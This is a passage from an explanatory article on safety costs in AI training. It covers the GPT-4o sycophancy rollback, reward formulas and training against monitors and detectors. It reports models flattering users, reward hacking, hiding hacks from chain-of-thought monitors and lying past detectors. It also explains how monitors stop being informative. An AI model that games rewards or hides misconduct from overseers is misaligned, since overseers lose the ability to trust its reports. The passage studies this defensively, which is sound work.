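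The labels used to fit the correction should also come from a different source than the evaluation. Han used the same AI judge to fit the correction and grade the final models, so an error in that judge would affect both steps. Two further tests reduce this concern. A correction fitted to another model's labels gave nearly the same result (6.6% harmful answers, compared with 6.1%). A human annotator also labeled 200 answers without seeing the judges' verdicts. Extrapolating the human labels to all the answers gives harm rates of 13.6% for the raw budget and 8.2% for the calibrated one. Both rates are higher than the judge's, but the calibrated budget still has the lower one.

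Even a calibrated average describes only the training prompts. Han chose harmful prompts with which the untrained model only sometimes complied, so a 10% rate on those is not comparable with a 10% rate on the test prompts, let alone on users' requests. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains a robot arm in simulated video using the repair from Girgis and colleagues, has a similar gap. Its limit of 0.2 applies to the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities that a network predicts for an attempt. The selected policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, but about one in six of the robot's successful attempts in the main simulated tests involved a collision. The paper cautions that meeting the predicted limit does not establish safety in deployment.

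The next thing to ask for is the multiplier's history, though it needs interpreting. A multiplier at zero can mean that the model is safe or that the scorer understates harm. A multiplier that keeps climbing may mean that the limit is strict and training was too short. When Han set the harm budget at 5%, the multiplier was still rising at the end of training and the estimated harm rate was 9%, so the model had become safer without reaching its limit. But a steady climb can also come from a scorer that overstates harm, from standardization that cancels the multiplier, or from prompts on which every answer is equally harmful. Such prompts raise the average cost, but the model learns nothing about safety from them because their answers all have the same cost. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) describes another cause. Its multiplier responds to measured costs,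 while the policy learns from predicted ones. If the predictor misses a certain unsafe action, the multiplier can grow without limit while the policy stays unsafe.

The multiplier's history should include its starting value and the full update rule. *SafeDojo* trains for only 20 to 100 updates, so the multiplier has little time to move from its starting value. On one task, starting values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 led to safe success rates of 38%, 58% and 26%, so choosing the starting value still amounted to tuning a weight. Extra terms in the update rule can also shift the budget, as bias does. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) added a second safety signal to the rule and calculated that this effectively tightened the limit by about 0.001 cost units. That was too little to matter, but a larger coefficient would have changed the effective limit without changing the number in the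 specification.

An auditor with the code and a sample of logged scores can test whether the multiplier reaches the update without any training, which makes this the easiest of these things to test. The auditor computes the advantages for one group of answers twice, once with the multiplier at zero and once at its logged value. If the two sets are the same, the penalty had no effect on what the model learned from that group. It helps to include some groups in which only the harm scores vary, because a multiplier that changes the advantages in mixed groups can still vanish in those.

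## How released chat models combined their reward signals

A reward signal can also lose influence when developers add other signals to it. OpenAI believes this happened in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them even when this was bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. After monitoring early use over the weekend, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, late on Sunday night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

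OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with the GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out during the rollback and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published on May 2, described several changes. OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, which is what the chatbot retains about a user. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

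OpenAI published no weights, but a made-up example shows how a signal can lose influence while its weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If engineers keep the primary signal's weight at 1 and add the ratings with a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w and 0.6 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4.

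Now suppose a second training change adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's score. This change alone is also harmless, since the candid answer still scores higher, at 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.97 to 0.92. OpenAI often tests adjustments independently and then combines them, and each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own.

### What the tests measured

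Before the launch, OpenAI's usual offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. But the update had added the thumbs ratings to the reward, and a model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on a test that counts them. The A/B test was therefore poor evidence that the new signal was harmless.

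The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. Their main concern was its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' doubts and the good results. It launched the update because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

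OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It promised an optional early trial for interested users, more emphasis on long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and fuller release notes. The company had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effects to be subtle. Neither account specifies a maximum level of sycophancy or how much weight user ratings would have in future.

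### What a limit on sycophancy would have required

To put a separate limit on sycophancy, OpenAI would first have needed a definition that a program could score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the probability that a model agrees with a user's false belief, averaged over prompts that express or imply one. The paper proposes capping this average at its value for the base model, meaning the model before RLHF.

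They also work out when training would raise it. Let p be the share of the base model's answers to a prompt that agree with the false belief. In an idealized version of RLHF, training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the training.

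Suppose the base model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, every correcting answer earns 0, and β is 1. Training then raises the share of agreeing answers to about 54%. If the base model agreed only 1% of the time, the share would rise to less than 3%, so training has fairly little effect when the base model already gives the correct facts a high probability.

Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction to the reward is a penalty for agreement. For a single prompt, the penalty is ln(m₁/m₀)/β, which equals 1 in this example and brings the share back to 30%. To apply it, a team must be able to detect agreement reliably. The team must also know which beliefs are false, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

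Even a perfect detector of this kind would have missed part of the GPT-4o problem, because a chatbot can fuel someone's anger or encourage an impulsive decision without endorsing any false statement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy more broadly, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, which fits OpenAI's description better but is harder to score. Comparing the model with its base version also doesn't count any sycophancy the base version already had.

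A general safety score may not cover flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chat model trained with separate reward models for helpfulness, safety and the likelihood that users will give an answer a "love" reaction. The separate safety model offers some protection against trading safety for popularity, but none of the three models is specifically for flattery.

With a suitable score, a limit would have had a clear advantage over a fixed penalty, because its multiplier would adjust automatically to the weight on user ratings. In the example of the candid and flattering answers, a penalty of 0.1 on flattery is enough when user ratings have a weight of 0.5, but the penalty has to exceed 0.3 when they have a weight of 1. Han's experiments suggest that the multiplier would also need a scorer with an accurate average.

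Measuring sycophancy separately, without changing the training, would have kept this update from the public if OpenAI had set a limit that blocked the launch. A test would probably have caught the change, since OpenAI recognized the problem within two days of watching real use. But OpenAI had used its existing evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. A limit on sycophancy during training might also have let OpenAI keep whatever was useful in the user ratings.

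OpenAI later scored GPT-5's answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard model's answers were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's for free users and 75% less often for paying ones. The card's section on sycophancy gives no weight or limit for the signal and doesn't state whether the scorer used in training also graded the offline test.

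### Llama 2: a rule that picks one score

Meta published its rule for combining signals in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on its open family of language models. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, Meta collected separate human comparisons for each and trained two reward models. For every answer, the training program uses only one of the two scores:

R = R_s if the prompt is tagged as risky or R_s < 0.15

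R = R_h otherwise

R_s is the safety score and R_h the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. The program then rescales the result and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Meta reported that on its safety test set, 89% of the answers scoring below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored below it. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt scores above 0.15, its reward depends on helpfulness alone, so an auditor would want to see how Meta assigned the tags.

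Meta's helpfulness and safety scores were not fully separate. Meta trained the helpfulness model partly on safety comparisons and included some helpfulness comparisons in the safety model's training data. On Meta's safety test, the safety model picked the preferred answer 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. The gap was wider, at 94.3% against 89.9%, for pairs in which annotators rated one answer significantly better.

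Switching between scores can also give a less safe answer a higher reward. Suppose an answer to an untagged prompt is nearly useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. If its safety score is 0.2, the reward is the helpfulness score, 0.05. If its safety score falls to 0.1, the rule uses the safety score instead, and the reward doubles to 0.1. This probably did little harm, because a helpful answer gets a far higher reward than either, but readers can find the flaw only because Meta published the rule.

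### Safe-completions: multiplying the scores

OpenAI used a different formula for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company had previously trained models to either comply with or refuse a request, depending on the user's apparent intent. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when a question about igniting fireworks material read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

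Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. For prompts that involve safety, the reward is

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy has a safety score of 1, a severe violation has 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives.

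The table applies both companies' formulas to three invented answers to a question about fireworks. The Llama 2 columns show the score before rescaling.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Llama 2, tagged prompt | Llama 2, untagged prompt | Safe-completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 |

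Under Meta's rule, the detailed instructions earn 0.9 on an untagged prompt and 0.4 on a tagged one. OpenAI's product formula gives them 0.36 either way. Meta's rule favors the detailed instructions on an untagged prompt and the refusal on a tagged one, while OpenAI's formula favors general guidance in both cases. The comparison is only illustrative, since the companies' safety scores come from different models and may not measure the same thing.

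Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximizing helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy, but multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores sets a hard limit only when safety is zero. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and perfect safety gets a reward of 0.6. A bolder version that scores 0.8 on both gets a higher reward, 0.64. A drop in safety from 1 to 0.8 raises the reward if helpfulness rises by more than a quarter. OpenAI reserves the middle of the safety scale for minor violations, so the model should be giving up only a little safety in such cases.

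The product has no weight to lower. If an engineer multiplied every helpfulness score by five, every reward would grow fivefold and the ranking would stay the same, unlike in the courier example. But a company can still change the trade-off by changing what counts as unsafe, as OpenAI did when it adopted the new training. Its old policy on illicit behavior ruled out requests that sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing, while its new one rules out answers that would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work. The new policy may well be better, but an auditor who compared only the formulas from before and after such a change would find no difference.

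As with any combined reward, the product alone doesn't show the individual scores. A reward of 0.36 could be 0.9 × 0.4 or 0.4 × 0.9. But OpenAI's engineers could log both scores before the program multiplies them.

### How well did multiplication work?

In their most controlled test, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one with the old refusal method and one with safe-completions. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an AI grader judged four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on others, apart from a small decline on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were over a point more helpful on a four-point scale than the other model's, mostly because it didn't simply refuse.

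Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the same two models on requests related to illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the other model's. They also rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers clearly unsafe, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because OpenAI also changed the examples that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. The new examples taught it to choose between a direct answer, a partial one and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with refusal training. They mention Safe RLHF as earlier work but don't test a separate cost with a multiplier, or a weighted sum of the same two scores. Multiplication can go wrong, as it did in Girgis and colleagues'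 driving experiment, where a single failed check reduced the whole reward to zero. The intermediate safety scores may have helped OpenAI avoid that problem.

Yuan and colleagues reported safety and helpfulness separately. They graded helpfulness only for safe answers, so a dangerous but useful answer couldn't raise the average helpfulness score. They also graded how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5's reasoning version were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so the new training doesn't account for all of the improvement.

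### What developers disclosed in 2026

The published formula covers only the part of GPT-5's training that used safety-related prompts. OpenAI also rewarded the model for avoiding sycophancy, but its descriptions of these two signals don't explain how they were combined with each other or with rewards for correct answers. OpenAI had blamed an unexpected interaction between signals for the failure of the GPT-4o update.

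OpenAI disclosed less about how it trained its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in its training section that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning and that this helps it follow safety policies, but the section names no reward signals. The part of the card on alignment adds that OpenAI used many worked examples to teach the model its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, and that training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions. It doesn't give the size of these penalties or explain how they combine with the reward for completing a task. The card still calls one of its main safety measures "safe completion", but the training section doesn't reveal whether OpenAI still multiplies the two scores.

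The same card reports that, in simulated workplace tasks designed to tempt models into mistakes, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 6.8% of the relevant tests, against 38% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With an added policy that told the models when to ask the user for approval, the rates were 4.3% for Astra and 7.4% for Sol. OpenAI also published the penalty it applies to long answers when scoring a test of medical advice for professionals. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It gave no comparable figure for the penalties on cheating and unauthorized actions in training.

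Anthropic disclosed even less about its rewards. The training section of its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 says that post-training aimed to align the model's behavior with the values in Claude's constitution, a public document. The section does not mention any reward signal, weight or safety limit. The card does include a review of training data for reward hacking and lying during reinforcement learning, so outsiders learn something about what went wrong. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods for the previous versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, as undisclosed.

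## What happens to a safety measure once a model is trained on it

A safety cost becomes a poorer test once a model trains on it, as the thumbs ratings did in the GPT-4o update. The cost can then fall because the model behaves better or because the scorer catches less of its unsafe behavior.

Suppose the courier team counts violations with a camera that catches 90% of them, so it records an average of 3.6 of the fast route's four violations per shift. After training, the recorded average is 0.9. The robot may now commit one violation per shift, with the camera still catching 90%, or it may commit three in places where the camera catches only 30%. The budget, the multiplier and the cost curve would look the same in both cases, but someone who followed the robot for a few shifts could tell them apart.

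That person provides a held-out measurement, one that does not influence training. Han's human annotator served much the same purpose in the budget experiments. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) describes a code-writing experiment in which the median suspicion score was zero in every run that trained on that score. The share of answers that involved cheating ranged from about 9% to 94% across those runs, and only held-out tests could distinguish them.

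### One test, two uses

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott imagines a team with a list of ideas for training an aligned model, only 10% of which work. The team also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the team trains 100 models without using the test and then tests them all, 9 of the 10 aligned models and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

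Now suppose the team penalizes the model during training whenever it fails the test. If a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass, MacDermott expects training to make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near 10%. He presents this second figure as likely, since nobody can be sure how the penalty would affect training.

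Holding the test back from training is expensive because only 18 of the 100 models pass, so the team would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does. A company that can afford only one large training run would get a warning from a failed test but would have no model to use instead.

The example also uses assumptions that favor the test. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of models were aligned and they were twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass would raise the chance of alignment to only 2%. One commenter adds that ideas for training probably succeed or fail together, so a second attempt may be no better than the first.

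A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. It starts from Bayes' theorem:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds of alignment are 1 to 9, and multiplying them by the ratio in brackets, which is 9, gives even odds. Training on the test may reduce the ratio, but it may also produce more aligned models. If it reduced the ratio to 1 and raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the team would have a 60% chance of getting an aligned model, compared with 50% if it held the test back. The reply concludes that neither policy is always better.

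The argument seems right, but it helps a developer more than an auditor. At a ratio of 1, aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, so the test can no longer show whether a particular model is aligned. The team might have a better model but would need a second test to find out whether the share of aligned models had risen to 60% or stayed at 10%.

Even a held-out test can become less reliable with repeated use. MacDermott notes that developers usually use the scores from earlier attempts to choose what to try next, so they can accidentally end up with a model that suits the test. He considers this a much smaller problem in practice than training directly on the test.

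### Gemini 4 Argon and the misplaced penalty

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with another model's help, for signs of cheating that the answer alone might not show. In October 2026, Google published an example of what can happen when a training penalty affects the reasoning.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a reward hack, a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The passage gives three results:

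| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who only searched the reasoning for hacking terms would have reported a large improvement. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The use of hacking terms fell much more sharply, perhaps because the model said less about each hack.

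Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that set the reward no longer had access to the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop. The comparison is weaker evidence about what caused the 26% rise, since a model can also learn to hack more from the task reward alone. At the end of the run with the penalty, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks, so its reasoning was still useful as evidence, though less so than before.

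Google gives the run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Such a penalty can remove the evidence of a shortcut and leave the shortcut in place. The mistake would also have been hard to find from a specification, because penalizing shortcuts is sensible and the fault lay in which part of the model's output the penalty applied to.

Keeping penalties away from the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative to a monitor. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that reasoning became less informative under task reward alone in two settings, mathematics problems and formal proofs, and that the decline was faster when the model also trained against the monitor.

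### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, December 2025) also trains a model on what it writes about its own conduct, but with a different reward. The model first answers the user, then writes a separate report, the confession, on how it behaved. The answer earns its usual reward. The report is rewarded only for honesty, and nothing in it changes the reward for the answer.

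Suppose a model can do a task properly for a reward of 0.7, or take a shortcut that the grader doesn't notice for 0.9. If admitting the shortcut reduced the reward by 0.5, a model that admitted it would get 0.4 and one that denied it would get 0.9, so training would favor denial. If the answer and the model's report on how it did the task are rewarded separately, the answer gets 0.9 whatever the report contains, and the report gets, say, 1 if it is accurate and 0 if it isn't. A model that takes the shortcut then does best by admitting it.

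The model also still earns the most reward by taking the shortcut, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. Rewarding confessions therefore makes misconduct easier to see but doesn't discourage it. To discourage the shortcut, the team would have to improve the answer grader or fix the task. The team could use the confessions to find the tasks that need fixing, but deducting points from each answer that came with a confession would bring back the incentive to deny.

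According to *Split Personality Training* (Dietz et al., 2026), the method had low false-negative rates, meaning that when the model misbehaved, its report usually admitted it. An overseer would also want to know the rate of false confessions, because a model that always confessed would have no false negatives. If 20 of 1,000 answers involve misconduct and the model admits 90% of those, it makes 18 true confessions. If it also confesses falsely after 5% of the other 980 answers, it makes 49 false confessions, and only about a quarter of its confessions are true.

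Models can make false confessions. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) studied confessions from 14 models in which researchers had implanted a quirk. The confession rate varied greatly with the quirk and with which of three prompts the researchers used. A control model, trained on the output of a model without a quirk, also gave a specific and alarming-sounding confession. It matched none of the implanted quirks, and the wording of the question largely determined its details. The models weren't trained with OpenAI's method, so the result doesn't give that method's error rate. But it suggests that a confession is a reason to investigate and shouldn't count as a finding by itself.

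The honesty reward also depends on a grader that can recognize an honest report. If the grader can't tell what the model did, training will favor whichever report is most convincing. In related experiments, OpenAI trained models on invented documents about situations where a rule prevents the model from finishing a task. The documents described a reward either for secretly breaking the rule or for admitting failure. How honest the models were in later alignment evaluations depended on what they had learned the grader would reward.

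That finding gives reason for both hope and caution about confessions. A model that responds to what graders want can learn to report honestly when they want honesty, but its honesty in that setting may be a poor guide to its honesty elsewhere. A useful test would need cases where the researchers already know what the model did and nothing suggests to the model that a grader will reward an admission.

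### Follow-up designs

Separately rewarded kinds of training can still change the same weights. Dietz and colleagues point out that confession training changes the weights that produce the ordinary answers, so it could in theory make those answers worse. Their own method trains honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the program switches on only for the report. Training the adapter can't change the model's answers because the adapter is off when the model produces them.

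The protection works in only one direction. The adapter modifies the main model's output, so further training of the main model may also change the reports. A team would probably have to retest the reporter after each round of that training.

Dietz and colleagues also describe an earlier method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, which taught models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. The training carried over to adversarial tests, where the models admitted hidden objectives. This is encouraging because researchers can easily check a factual mistake, but they can check a hidden objective only when they have planted it themselves.

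### Which signals to train on

Google's run and OpenAI's confessions method both rewarded the model based on its account of its own conduct. In Google's run, mentioning a shortcut could reduce the model's reward, and the account became less informative. In OpenAI's method, an admission carries no penalty and an accurate one earns reward. The harm in Google's run therefore came from what the training rewarded, and it doesn't show that every reward on a model's account of itself is harmful.

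Some people favor a stricter rule. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, says developers should train only on the final output and never on the methods they use to detect misbehavior, because they will soon need those methods to work. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs because, he argues, it rewards bad behavior that looks good. His objection would apply to the cost model in Safe RLHF and most of the other safety costs that language-model developers use.

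*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, which reports Wentworth's view, is more permissive, arguing that almost all alignment training uses imperfect measures of good behavior, so developers have to decide which to train on and which to save for evaluation. It cites several experiments in which training against a detector worked. In one, from the research group FAR, models lied less than 25% of the time when trained with a lie detector that caught over 80% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model, or a different training method. Models trained by reinforcement learning with a detector that caught fewer than about 70% of lies lied more than 85% of the time. In another experiment, from Anthropic, a model trained to get flawed code past a monitor could use its reasoning to do so against either of two monitors alone, but not against both together.

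These results make a flat ban hard to defend, though a lying rate of up to 25% is still poor. The FAR researchers could tell the honest models from the ones that had learned to get past the detector only because they had a way to count lies that the training did not use. In a comment quoted in the same post, Bronson Schoen makes a similar point about training on a model's internal activity. If the bad behavior disappears and no held-out detector remains, the model may have just become harder to read. He also worries that companies will use such methods until someone else proves them harmful.

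Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies that breaking one kind of detector may leave others working. He is less worried about training against a fixed detector than about training against one that the team keeps retraining as the model changes, because a team can probably replace a fixed detector with a new one afterwards. On this view, measurements can be held out to different degrees. Two AI judges trained on the same labels can share errors, as the members of an ensemble do, so training a model on one makes the other less useful as an independent check. A physical count of collisions has little in common with either judge.

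If a team keeps a separate safety cost, the best measure to train on is one of what the system did, such as causing a collision or making an unauthorized payment, from a scorer that is accurate on the system's current behavior. The team should read the system's written reasoning but not penalize it. It can reward confessions for accuracy as long as admitting something never lowers the task reward, but it then has to check some of them against cases where it knows the truth. It should also keep at least one test of the same harm out of training, using a test that works differently from the training scorer, and record how many versions of the model it tried before one passed. In MacDermott's example, a pass on the sixth attempt is as good evidence as a pass on the first only if the team made no use of the five failures.

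## What auditors are told about training objectives

An auditor can find out which measures a team trained on, and which it held back as tests, only if the team kept a record. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, now requires some records of this kind. Two of its annexes list what developers have to document about their training objectives.

### The EU's documentation rules

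*Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes in its online guide to the Act, covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Its May 2026 wording requires developers to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", "the relevance of the different parameters", and their key design choices, with reasons. They must also describe any trade-offs they made in meeting the Act's requirements for these systems, list foreseeable unintended outcomes, and explain why their performance metrics are appropriate. The documentation must include test logs, test reports dated and signed by the responsible people, and relevant changes over the system's lifetime.

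*Annex XI* has a shorter list for general-purpose models. It repeats the phrases about optimization and parameters almost word for word, but adds "as applicable". Developers must disclose more about models that pose a systemic risk, meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. They must also describe how they evaluated the model, with criteria, metrics and results, and, where applicable, how they adapted it through alignment and fine-tuning.

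Few people may see either file. The European Commission says developers of general-purpose models give the documentation only on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers. Companies that build products on a model receive a different set of information, listed in *Annex XII*, and the public gets a summary of the training content. The file on a high-risk system is for national authorities and the bodies that certify some products. These annexes therefore give journalists and independent researchers no right to see a reward function.

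The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers a year later (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The high-risk duties, including Annex IV, do not apply yet. An amendment moved the deadline for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for others to August 2028 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time. The delay affects Annex IV, the more useful list for auditors of training objectives, which covers trade-offs, test logs and changes.

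### Could a developer leave out the weights?

Neither annex mentions rewards, penalties or safety budgets. If the courier robot counted as a high-risk system, its developer could write that it optimizes for completed deliveries, with a deduction for driving on crowded pavements, and that deliveries have the greater influence. That description is true whether the penalty is 2, which leads to one violation per shift, or 0.5, which leads to four.

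A similar description of a general-purpose model would probably satisfy Annex XI. The word "parameters" might cover reward weights, but in machine learning it usually means the numbers inside the network, as it does in the annex's phrase "number of parameters". A developer can also explain a parameter's relevance without giving its value. But the annex also requires a detailed description and the reasons for key design choices, and a regulator could reasonably argue that how heavily training penalizes a violation is a key design choice.

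Annex IV would give that regulator more information. Its clause on trade-offs covers only the technical solutions that developers adopt to meet the Act's requirements, but those include risk management, which arguably covers a penalty for unsafe driving. The regulator might also find the four violations in the test logs, even if the weight stayed secret.

Keeping a separate cost would not close the gap by itself. The developer could write that the robot maximizes deliveries subject to a limit on violations, without stating what the limit is. Annex XI also has no item for recording changes. Developers must keep the file up to date, but if each version replaces the last, a reader of the current one can't tell that the limit rose from 1 in March to 4 in April.

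### Reward Reports

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a fuller record called a Reward Report, which documents what a system is optimizing for and which developers revise for as long as the system is in use. Gilbert and colleagues contrast it with model cards, the short descriptions that many developers publish with a model. A model card describes a model at one moment, and even a series of cards wouldn't explain why the designers chose a particular learning method or what evidence would change their minds.

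A Reward Report has six sections:

| Section | Some of what developers record |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward function was in use |
| Optimization intent | Metrics inside the reward, metrics kept out of it, and known cases of reward hacking |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how people can contest its decisions |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward and how they measure its parts |
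| Evaluation | Test results, and the safety standards that the system must meet |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what should trigger an early review, and a changelog |

The section on intent distinguishes performance metrics, which are in the reward or help designers tune the system, from oversight metrics, which stay out of the reward. For each oversight metric, developers explain why they left it out and why someone needs to watch it. A report on GPT-4o in April 2025 would have listed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a performance metric, so a reader could have seen that the A/B test measured something the model had been trained on. But it would have listed sycophancy as an oversight metric only if someone had thought to add it.

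The implementation section includes questions about whether the designers scaled several terms to make one objective, and how they chose the scaling. Auditors of driving rewards had to write to authors to get similar information. But a developer could answer the scaling question as worded with "by trial and error until the car drove well", without giving any weights. Another question covers engineering tricks that had a surprisingly strong effect on performance, and one of the paper's examples is normalization. Developers who use GRPO could note there that their standardization step may cancel a safety multiplier.

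Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the key difference from other documentation. It records when the developers changed the system, what prompted the change, and what they learned from running it. A review might happen early if an oversight metric passes a safety threshold, or if a group with the right to demand an audit does so. Such a threshold resembles a safety budget applied outside training.

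For their main example, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a report on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in August 2022. Users could flag its answers as biased, inappropriate or lacking context, and Meta planned to use this feedback in later updates. Meta had published the underlying language model and its model cards, and the researchers corresponded with the designers. Writing the report led them to ask which metrics Meta used to judge the chatbot, such as the length of conversations or the ratio of negative to positive feedback. They also asked how often Meta would retrain it, which outputs would make Meta take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. The choice of metric could matter a great deal, since a chatbot trained for long conversations may learn to keep people talking whether or not it helps them.

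The paper also includes reports on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project, which show that the template fits quite different systems. The team set up a public collection to which others could contribute, but did not test whether a Reward Report helps a reviewer find a fault. The BlenderBot report also depended on designers who were willing to answer questions.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a companion paper on policy, expressed the hope that the reports would become part of government conformity assessments and eventually of certification. The EU's annexes include some of the same items but don't cover how developers scaled the terms of a reward. Voluntary disclosures in the 2026 system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude don't include reward weights either.

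### Objectives that no signal measures

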